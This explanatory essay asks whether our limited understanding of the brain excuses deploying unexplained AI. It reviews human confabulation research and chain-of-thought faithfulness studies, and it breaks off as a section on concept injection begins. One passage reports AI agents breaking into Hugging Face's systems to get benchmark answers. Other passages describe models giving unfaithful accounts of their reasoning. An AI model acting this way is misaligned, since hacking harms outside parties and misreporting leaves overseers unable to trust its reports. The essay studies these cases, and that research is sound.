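# Does our ignorance of the brain excuse unexplained AI? Comparisons between explaining AI systems and explaining human and animal minds

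## What is the comparison between AI systems and brains meant to show?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a neural network, a large mathematical system that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The companies that build these systems can see what goes in and what comes out, but often cannot say why a given input led to a given output. Engineers call such a system a black box. Its opacity is the degree to which a given person does not know what produces its decisions, whether because the system is complex, its owner keeps it secret, or the person lacks the expertise to follow it. When interviewers asked the heads of Google and OpenAI why they release black boxes, both answered that nobody fully understands the human mind either.

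Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, made this comparison on the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in April 2023. He told the interviewer, Scott Pelley, that people in the field cannot quite tell why a chatbot gave a particular answer or got something wrong, according to the CBS News transcript, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* Pelley asked how Google could then have "turned it loose on society". Pichai replied: "I don't think we fully understand how a human mind works either." The broadcast then moved on to a short story that Google's chatbot had written, without including any explanation from Pichai of what he thought followed from the comparison.

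In Geneva on 30 May 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, that OpenAI had not solved interpretability, the research that tries to explain an AI system's behaviour from its internal parts and their activity. Thompson asked whether that was an argument against releasing new, more powerful models. Altman answered, "We don't understand what's happening in your brain at a neuron-by-neuron level," according to the machine-made transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Sam Altman (remote) and Nick Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He said people can still follow rules and be asked to explain what they think. He added that the behaviour of OpenAI's systems was "extremely well characterized".

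Altman had already made a similar comparison at Davos that January. He said that he could not look into another person's brain but could ask for their reasoning and judge whether it sounded reasonable, and that AI systems would eventually be able to explain their reasoning too (World Economic Forum, 2024). In May he told Harvard Magazine (2024) that he was unsure whether anyone could learn exactly what every artificial neuron does, or whether that was the right question.

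Developers have not grown more confident since. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but that the model's overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". He added that results become harder to interpret as the systems become more capable. Chris Olah (2026), in remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*, said that models remain in important ways mysterious even to the people who train them. Olah co-founded Anthropic, which makes Claude, and leads its research into what happens inside the models. In an interview for Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), Altman said of models that are becoming superhuman in some respects, "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

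### How training differs from programming

In ordinary software, a person decides on each behaviour. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because somebody programmed it to. But when a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it picks one word over another.

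A neural network consists of many small units, which engineers call neurons by loose analogy with the brain. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The output is the unit's activation. With this function, if a unit receives the numbers 2 and 1 and its weights are 0.5 and −3, the sum is −2, so the activation is 0. If the second weight were −0.5, the activation would be 0.5. In a finished network the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

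Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds in a piece of text, say "peanut butter and" (Google's James Manyika used this example on *60 Minutes*), and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word. Say it gives "jelly" 10 per cent. A formula turns this into a penalty, L, usually the negative logarithm of the probability, which here comes to about 2.3. Calculus then shows for each weight, w, whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and the program shifts the weight slightly the other way from whatever makes things worse:

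w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

where η is a small number that fixes the size of the step. On the next attempt "jelly" may get 12 per cent, and the penalty drops to about 2.1. The program repeats this an enormous number of times over a vast body of text. Later stages of training score whole answers or finished tasks instead of single words, but they adjust the weights in a similar way. The score that the procedure works to improve is the training objective. Developers choose the objective, the data and the layout of the network. Nobody chooses the weights.

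Developers often describe AI systems as "grown". Amodei compares the process to raising a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis but cannot predict the exact shape. Olah contrasts AI systems with an airplane, which engineers understand because they designed every part of it.

This ignorance is unusual because the network's makers can see every number in it. Anthropic wrote in October 2023 that its researchers understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, but did not understand why that mathematics resulted in the behaviour they saw. Anyone with the weights and enough patience could recompute an answer by hand, but doing so would not tell them whether a slightly different question would produce a dangerous answer.

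The engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could have said what every number in it meant, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book that warns against building superhuman AI. With a trained network, researchers have to work out the meanings afterwards, and there are a great many of them. Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer, estimated in an interview with CBS News that the largest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections.

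Labelling the parts of an AI system would only partly explain it, because the labels would not show how the parts combine to produce a decision. That holds even if Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is right. In October 2026 he estimated that nearly 90 per cent of neurons in one open model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Many researchers had believed that neurons mix functions far more than that. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reported that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture".

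### One chess move, explained three ways

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three "stances" a person can take towards a thing to explain or predict what it does, and they help identify what is missing. A chess player that moves its queen out of danger can illustrate them.

From the physical stance, we explain the move by the state of the player's matter and the laws of nature. If the player is a computer, that means tracing the voltages in its chips from one state to the next until the move appears on the screen. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* notes that predicting a chess computer's moves this way would be an enormous task, though possible in principle. From the design stance, we explain the move by how the player is built to work. The program lists the legal moves, looks several turns ahead, scores the positions and picks the best, and every line of play that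 kept the queen in place got a low score. We can explain this without knowing the voltages, just as we can tell what a clock will show in fifteen minutes without examining its springs. From the intentional stance, we explain the move by beliefs and desires that we can ascribe to the player, such as wanting to keep its queen and believing that the bishop is about to take it.

Deep Blue could be explained from all three stances: physical, design and intentional. Chess players predict a human opponent almost entirely from the intentional stance, without thinking about neurons. The developers of a trained network have all of its arithmetic, which is close to a complete physical explanation, and talk of what the model "wants" or "believes" often predicts its behaviour tolerably well. They lack a design explanation, because they designed the training procedure and the procedure produced the mechanism.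 The comparison with the brain is apt here, since nobody has a designer's account of the brain either.

Altman's Geneva answer is sensible in Dennett's terms. The intentional stance is enough for people to deal with one another, so perhaps it is enough for dealing with AI. That depends on how well people can keep predicting what a system does from the beliefs and desires they ascribe to it, especially in situations nobody has tried yet.

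Altman's point about asking for reasons needs a further distinction. An explanation of a decision identifies what produced it, while a justification gives reasons why it was right. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example in which a Claude model added 36 and 59 without writing out the steps. One path inside the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That method justifies the answer, but it is a false explanation of how the model reached it.

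The difference between justifying an answer and explaining the mechanism that produced it hardly matters for a sum, because anyone can check the justification. It matters a good deal when a bank turns down a loan, because there may be good reasons for a refusal that something else caused. The test Altman described at Davos, whether the reasoning "sounds reasonable", is a test of justification, so it can show that a decision was defensible but not what the system will do next.

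### Three uses of the same comparison

People who liken AI to the brain often have different purposes. Some want to borrow methods. Anthropic's researchers, for example, followed neuroscientists who alter activity in one spot of a brain and watch what changes. They found that Claude, when writing a rhyming couplet, had selected "rabbit" as the closing word before it began the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" concept inside the network, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. Amodei likewise hopes for an "MRI for AI". These methods don't settle whether to release a model, and if anything the researchers who draw the parallel want to look inside models more. How far they will get is uncertain. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that by December 2025 the Google DeepMind team had stopped pursuing complete understanding of models in favour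 of narrower work on safety.

Other people use the comparison to predict behaviour. They reason that a network that resembles a mind and learned from human writing may act roughly as a person would. Laboratories test a model much as one would test a person, by giving it a task and watching, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described. But OpenAI's leaders warn against relying on the resemblance. Pachocki wrote that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process, so nobody can assume it extends principles to new situations as a human would. Altman told the same Geneva audience that he tries to think of AI as "an alien intelligence".

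An incident from July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell whether AI agents treat rules as people do. OpenAI agents that had been set to solve a coding benchmark broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts a library of AI models, to get the answers. Pachocki reports that the agents respected one boundary, which was not to manipulate people, and overstepped others. A person who refused to manipulate people would probably also hesitate to break in. But one agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the exploit was out of scope and that its peers were doing it anyway, an excuse people often make.

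The remaining use is as an excuse for deploying what nobody understands. Neither Pichai nor Altman laid it out as an argument, but to work as an answer to Pelley's question it has to run something like this:

1. Nobody can fully explain how a brain produces a decision.
2. We reasonably rely on people all the same.
3. AI systems differ from people in no respect that matters here.
4. So we may accept AI systems that nobody can explain.

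The conclusion needs all three premises. If neuroscientists could explain people's decisions, relying on people would not be a precedent for relying on something unexplained. If it were unreasonable to rely on people, we should trust people less. And if AI differs from people in some way that bears on trust, then it could be reasonable to rely on people but not on AI.

Pichai stated only the claim about the brain, which hardly anybody disputes. The word "fully" matters even in that claim, because two things can both be less than fully understood and still be understood to very different degrees. Most of the quarrel is over whether AI is relevantly like a person. AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) reported a reply to Pichai from the linguist Emily Bender, who objected that people are not something companies turn loose on society. Academics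 have a related dispute about double standards. It concerns what may be called the equal opacity argument, which holds that human decisions are as opaque as those of AI, so AI should not have to meet a higher standard of explanation.

Altman's answer also contains a more modest argument, and it is a good one. Thompson's question suggested that a company should not release what it does not understand. If the principle behind this is that nobody should rely on anything without knowing how it works, then people are a counterexample, and Altman needs only the claims about brains and about our reliance on people to show it. The argument answers one objection to release, but it gives no reason to think that a release is safe. For that, Altman cited the observed behaviour of OpenAI's models.

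The argument also depends on what "accept" means. It may mean that a person uses a chatbot to draft a letter, that a company sells one to hundreds of millions of customers, or that a legislature leaves the seller unregulated. Someone could accept the first and reject the others. The human precedent does not support leaving the seller unregulated, since no one can explain a surgeon's brain and governments still license surgeons. For some decisions, the law already requires more of AI than a good record. Amodei notes that lenders cannot use opaque models in mortgage assessments where the law requires an explanation.

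Amodei's position shows how much the senses can differ. His company sells models that it does not fully understand, but he expected far more autonomous systems within a few years and wrote that it would be "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". On that view, how much ignorance is tolerable depends on how much the system can do. Thompson had also asked about new and more powerful models, and Altman replied by pointing to the good behaviour of existing ones. Two years later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests.

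## How well can people explain their own decisions?

In Davos and Geneva, Altman relied on our being able to ask people for their reasons. That only helps if people know their reasons. Psychologists have tested this since at least the 1930s, often by secretly changing something that affects a choice and then asking the person to explain the choice. People do worse than most of us would expect, though not as badly as some popular accounts suggest.

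A self-explanation is the account a person or AI system gives of its own decision. It is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. An unfaithful self-explanation may be a lie or a confabulation, which is a false account that the speaker makes up without realizing it.

### The stockings and the job application

The best-known evidence comes from Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 review, *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their own studies, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When asked directly, nearly everyone denied that position could have made a difference. The interviewers could see the effect because they could compare all 52 choices,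 while each shopper knew only their own.

People also say they were influenced by things that had no detectable effect on them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the scene's impact.

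In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, most people failed to mention a hint that had helped them solve a problem, and some credited a hint that had not. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord moving as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that helped nobody. Everyone in this group said that the twirling had helped and that the moving cord had not.

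Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause such a decision, not by remembering how they made it. For example, someone who enjoyed a party says it was because of the guests, since that is why people generally enjoy parties.

If this is right, an outsider with the same common sense should do just as well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They gave women a file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five facts, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected each rating. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect their own ratings. Nisbett and Bellows measured each fact's actual effect by comparing the ratings of women whose file included it with the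 ratings of women whose file did not. In the table, 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

| Quality | Match between readers' reports and true effects | Match between readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the readers and the outsiders (0.98) were right about intelligence, where everybody knows what ought to count, but both groups did badly on the other qualities. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed a stricter test of self-knowledge, under which people show awareness of a cause only if their reports are more accurate than an outsider's guess.

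They also admitted weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. And a person who overlooks one cause may be right about another. In another study, students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, such cues raised the share of students who gave the expected word from 10 to 20 per cent. A student who said "My mother uses Tide" had missed the cue, but the cue might not have worked if the mother had used another brand.

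Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. A reanalysis of the job application study found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. The correlations also compare group averages for only five facts, so they cannot show whether a particular reader knew what had influenced her.

### When half the brain does the explaining

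Researchers have to infer that an ordinary person lacks access to a cause, but they can be much surer with split-brain patients. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of nerve fibres that connects the brain's two hemispheres. In most people the left hemisphere controls speech, and each hemisphere mainly controls the opposite hand. Each hemisphere also receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field, so after this surgery an experimenter can show something to one hemisphere without the information reaching the other.

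In the 1970s, the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga and his student Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of a split-brain patient known as P.S. and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, P.S. answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. His left hemisphere, which produced the answer, had seen his left hand pick the shovel but had not seen the snow. P.S. gave a reason that fitted, without any sign that he was guessing. In similar tests, a patient whose right hemisphere saw the command to walk would get up and say he was going to fetch a drink.

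These cases show that a person can explain an action fluently and sincerely with no access to its cause. They don't show how often this happens in people whose hemispheres are connected. Surgeons had cut the main route that normally carries this information between the hemispheres, and there were only a few patients, all with a history of serious epilepsy.

### The swapped photographs

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) got people with intact brains to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. In *How something can be said about Telling More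 Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) presented the method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many people had cited but no research programme had taken further.

Participants spotted only 46 of 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. Counting every sign of detection, including what they said afterwards, the figure was no more than 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues compared the reasons people gave for switched and unswitched choices and found them equally emotional, detailed and confident.

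Some of the explanations were confabulated. One man said "I like earrings!" about the face in his hand, but the woman he had chosen wore none. About 13 per cent of the explanations for switched choices mentioned something that only the face they had been handed had. Another 11 per cent fitted only the face the person had originally chosen. For example, someone holding a photo of a solemn woman praised her smile. Most of the rest don't show whether the person was confabulating, because a nice face or an appealing personality could belong to either woman. Among the explanations that clearly fitted only one face, nearly half fitted the original choice.

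IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain* takes such switches as evidence that people improvise their justifications on the spot. Johansson and colleagues mentioned a similarly radical reading, on which confabulation is normal and truthful reporting must be argued for. That goes too far, because being unable to tell confabulated explanations from truthful ones doesn't show that most explanations are confabulated. But it does mean that we can't rely on how an explanation sounds. This is a problem for Altman's Davos test of whether a person's reasoning sounds reasonable, because people can be just as confident and specific when explaining a choice they never made.

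It is also unclear whether participants were blind to the switches. In *This is the person you selected*, Sauerland (2014) found that people making evaluative choices missed only 27 per cent of switches at the time. Some people who seem to miss a switch may notice it and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between colour photographs on a computer, which switched eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56 per cent of the switches at the time, and afterwards they picked out 83 per cent of those they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, at switches they didn't mention. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the switches were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for the picture on the screen. Those eight were not confabulating,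 because they knew they had chosen a different picture.

With black-and-white faces, which are closer to the 2005 material, another 23 participants later identified only 29 per cent of the swaps they had let pass. Grassi and colleagues accept that their findings may not fully apply to card tricks, where there is some evidence against silent detection. In a related series of experiments, *Change blindness to choice blindness*, 85 per cent of the people who had reported nothing said they would notice a switch in a similar experiment. It would be strange to say that if they had already noticed one and kept quiet. Choice blindness is probably real, but less common than the original detection rate of 13 per cent suggests.

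Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to measure people's choices without relying on what they said about them. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral overlaid on a screen and freely chose which one to focus on. The two images pulsed out of step, so a computer could estimate from scalp electrodes which one a person was focusing on. The screen then showed the image the computer had identified or, a quarter of the time, the other one. Participants then reported which image they had focused on and how sure they were.

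Their reports matched the brain recordings 71 per cent of the time after true feedback and 57 per cent after false feedback. The more clearly the recording favoured one image, the more often people's reports matched it, even when the feedback was false. They were therefore drawing on inner evidence as well as on the screen. When that evidence was weak and noisy, they tended to accept the false feedback, and with confidence. After false feedback, confident reports were right only 46 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for hesitant ones.

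These percentages are rough, because the computer identified the right image only about 78 per cent of the time in training. Whenever it identified the wrong image, the feedback meant to be false was actually true, and a correct report was counted as a confabulation. The researchers had also warned participants that the feedback could be wrong, and they asked only what people had chosen, not why.

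### Knowing what you think and knowing what caused it

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that we know our sensations, feelings and plans, and what we are paying attention to, better than an observer does. But they doubted that we can observe the processes that lead to our decisions. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said that the solution had come with images of monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson were willing to believe that he had pictured the monkeys, but not that this was how he solved the problem.

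The last pair of stockings may have felt softer because of its position, so a shopper who said it felt softest may likewise have been telling the truth. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper on the stocking study, argues that sceptics wrongly expect introspection to reveal what caused a mental process, when it should be judged on whether it reveals the process itself. On this view, the shoppers' failure to detect the effect of position doesn't show that they were wrong about their own deliberations.

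This is a fair defence of introspection, but it will not reassure people affected by a decision, who often need to know about such hidden influences. Nisbett and Wilson showed students an interview with a college teacher who had a European accent. Half saw him act warmly and half saw him act coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating. They said that these had made them like him less, but their dislike of him had made them find his accent irritating. A recruiter could sincerely make the same mistake about a candidate.

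People explain themselves more accurately when the true cause is obvious and plausible. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you can say accurately why you dislike him. Training seems to help as well. Nearly all studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists found at least some agreement between the weight they said they gave each factor and the weight it had in their decisions, though there were also serious discrepancies. Nisbett and Wilson thought that these professionals were simply remembering rules they had learned. That may not be introspection, but the source of a broker's account matters little to a client if the account is true.

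Asking people for reasons may also be worthwhile because they then feel bound by the reasons they give. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) compares the gap between people's stated reasons and the causes of their decisions to a limitation of a method that turns a model's internal activity into English. The resulting description can identify an internal state without correctly explaining what it does.

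### Why a judge seems easier to understand than an algorithm

Most people feel that they understand other people's decisions fairly well. In *The Human Black-Box*, Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) argue that this feeling is partly an illusion and helps explain why opaque algorithms worry people more than opaque judges, recruiters and doctors.

People often become less sure that they understand something after trying to explain it, and three online experiments with about 400 people each used this drop in confidence to measure the illusion. Participants rated how well they understood how an expert or an algorithm makes a certain decision, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). Half of them had to write a detailed explanation before giving the rating. A larger drop indicates that more of the understanding was illusory.

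| Decision | Decider | Rating without explaining first | Rating after explaining | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of reoffending | Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 | 2.13 |
| | Algorithm | 3.96 | 3.03 | 0.93 |
| Video job interview | Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 | 2.18 |
| | Algorithm | 4.15 | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| Diagnosis from a scan | Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 | 1.75 |
| | Algorithm | 3.17 | 2.61 | 0.56 |

The drop was larger for the human in every case. Each rating in the table comes from a different group of people, but the pattern also appeared in two further experiments where the same people gave ratings before and after explaining.

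Those experiments tested the proposed cause, projection: people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another person does much the same, but they are less inclined to assume this about an algorithm. In the first, Bonezzi and colleagues told some of 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told the others that it is very hard. Those told it was easy showed a larger illusion about the judge (a drop of 1.38 points) than about the algorithm (0.72). Among those told it was hard, the drop for the judge was only 0.48 and did not differ reliably from the drop for the algorithm. In the second experiment, some participants first had to describe how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm. This reduced the drop for the radiologist from 1.06 to 0.36 but did not significantly change the drop for the algorithm.

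This is good evidence that projection makes people overconfident about human deciders, but weaker evidence that they understand humans and algorithms equally badly. Participants rated their own understanding, and the experiments did not test whether their explanations were correct. Even after explaining, participants rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.8 points higher than their understanding of the hiring algorithm. Projection may also be a reasonable method when the other person resembles you. For example, someone who has never studied law can guess that a judge will take a long criminal record seriously, and will usually be right.

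People may also accept unexplained decisions from experts for reasons other than the illusion. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts*, notes that becoming a judge takes years of fierce competition, so people may assume that a judge's methods are sound, whatever they are. Young adds that people could come to assume the same of an algorithm with a solid record of good decisions. Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that it may harm society to demand more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people whom we only think we understand. But if we have been overestimating how well we understand judges, we could also ask judges to explain themselves more.

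## Do AI systems explain themselves better or worse than people do?

At Davos, Altman predicted that AI systems would eventually be able to explain their reasoning to us. In a sense they already can. If you ask a chatbot why it recommended one laptop over another, it will immediately give reasons that usually sound sensible. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. Users can prompt this by adding "think step by step" to a question, and developers now train some models, known as reasoning models, to do it at length.

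Writing out the steps often improves the answer, because the model can split a problem into easier parts. The text also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer. To test whether it is, researchers do roughly what Maier did with his cord. They add something that influences the answer and check whether the model mentions it.

### Planting a hint

Researchers first put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer, say B. Then they ask the same question with a hint added, such as a remark that the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the hint probably made the difference, though models sometimes change their answers by chance, so one switch proves little. Finally, the researchers read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint. The score is:

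faithfulness = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hint

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted option on 200 of them. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, it scores 25 per cent. The other 800 answers don't count, because the hint didn't change them and so doesn't belong in their explanation.

The method goes back to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) review in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Turpin's team reordered the answer options in a prompt's examples so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked B when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The pattern never appeared in the models' reasoning, which justified B on other grounds.

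When Anthropic's researchers tested reasoning models in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent, according to Barez and colleagues. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) puts the rate in these tests below 20 per cent, but also notes that reasoning models are generally more faithful than other models.

These rates are close to those in Maier's study, where fewer than a third of participants mentioned the moving cord. But the cord was easy to miss, while the hint was in the text the models were given. A student who copied an answer from a note on the desk and then wrote out a derivation would not be confabulating. The test doesn't show whether a model is more like that student or like Maier's participants, because it only measures what the explanation leaves out.

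An explanation can also leave out the hint and be right about everything else. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. In some models, more than half of the explanations that a hint test had marked unfaithful were faithful by other measures. When models could use more computation to answer, they mentioned the hint up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. A hint could also influence the answer through the written reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

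Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and Barez and colleagues reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. The harm an omission does depends on what the reader needs. A derivation that leaves out the hint could still teach a student the method, but it would mislead an auditor who wants to know why the model chose that answer.

### Tampering and predicting

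Researchers can also test a chain of thought by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on those steps. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues in which answers often stayed the same. Models also correct their own mistakes without saying so. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure, 13, in a later step. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer from the model's.

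*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* identifies task difficulty as one factor in how much a model's written reasoning matters. This is plausible, since a model may do an easy sum without writing anything down but need written steps for a long proof. When it needs those steps, its chain of thought is more like a person's rough working than an explanation after the fact. Rough working is usually better evidence of how someone solved a problem than what they say about it the next day.

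A test similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson proposed for people gave a more encouraging result. Their test required people's reports to be more accurate than an outsider's guess. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model answered a question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted what it would do if details of the question changed, with and without seeing the explanation. Explanations from every model in the study improved the predictions, and those from the best-performing models corrected about a third of the wrong ones. The explanations therefore contained information about how the models decide.

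The models' explanations could also be badly wrong. In a dilemma about whether to swerve, one model chose not to, and its explanation implied that it would make the same choice if the pedestrians' genders were swapped. When the researchers swapped them, it chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma. Within one family of small open models, the larger ones explained themselves better, but there was no clear trend with size among the commercial models.

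A model's internal activity may be a better guide to whether a hint had an effect than its written explanation. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that before a model had written any reasoning, probes could predict whether it would use a hint as well as a second model that read the entire chain of thought. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than the second model. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) similarly uses internal activity to locate where written reasoning starts to diverge from the model's computation.

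Barez and colleagues conclude that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring but need further checks before anyone treats them as explanations. They had a language model classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning and estimated that 21.7 per cent based a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the reasoning is faithful. Among papers on medical AI, 14 of 35 relied on that assumption.

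Some researchers doubt that the existing tests suit self-explanations at all. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that asking a model to explain a decision may change the decision, so the explanation may not be of the one researchers wanted to study. The same can happen with people. In a review of 94 studies that Šekrst and Geld cite, thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on people's accuracy, but having to explain their thinking did change their performance.

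### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Hint tests can show that a model's explanation left something out, but not what happened inside the model. For a few simple tasks, researchers can compare the explanation with the mechanism. In the best-known case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and described carrying the 1, but it had actually worked out the rough size of the answer and its last digit separately. Anthropic's researchers traced the calculation by looking for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9.

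On the route that estimated the sum's rough size, a feature for adding a number near 57 fed into a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which activated a feature for sums near 92. These labels only roughly describe what the features respond to.

In the route for the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and numbers ending in 9 activated another feature, which worked like an entry in a memorised addition table and gave a last digit of 5. Neither route was enough alone, since many numbers are near 92 and many end in 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

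The researchers traced the sum again in the conversation where Claude gave its schoolbook explanation and found the same features as before, so Claude had used the same method both times.

They also checked that the addition-table feature did what its label suggested. It was active in some surprising places, including a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. That volume came out in 1995, 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. The model was adding 6 and 9 to predict the year's final digit. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports the same kinds of addition features in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

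Anthropic suggests that Claude describes its own method of addition incorrectly because it learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain sums from explanations written by people, who describe carrying the 1. But no one had written down how a neural network should add internally, so Claude developed its own method during training. Like the people Nisbett and Wilson studied, Claude gave a plausible explanation instead of the correct one, but it learned what counts as plausible from people, who add differently than it does.

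Comșa and Shanahan (2025) give a cruder example of the same problem in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini had no way of doing.

Claude's explanations of its reasoning sometimes match what it computed. Asked for the square root of 0.64, Claude said it had computed the square root of 64 as a step, and Anthropic's tracing of the network confirmed this. Asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it inside the network. When they gave Claude a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and invented steps that led to that answer. All three explanations could look equally plausible to a reader. But these are only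 a handful of cases, and the tracing captures only a fraction of what the model computes, even on short prompts.

### Can a model detect a planted thought?

Claude's mistake about addition doesn't show that models have no access to their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic looked for such access by planting a state in a model and asking the model about it, a method called concept injection.

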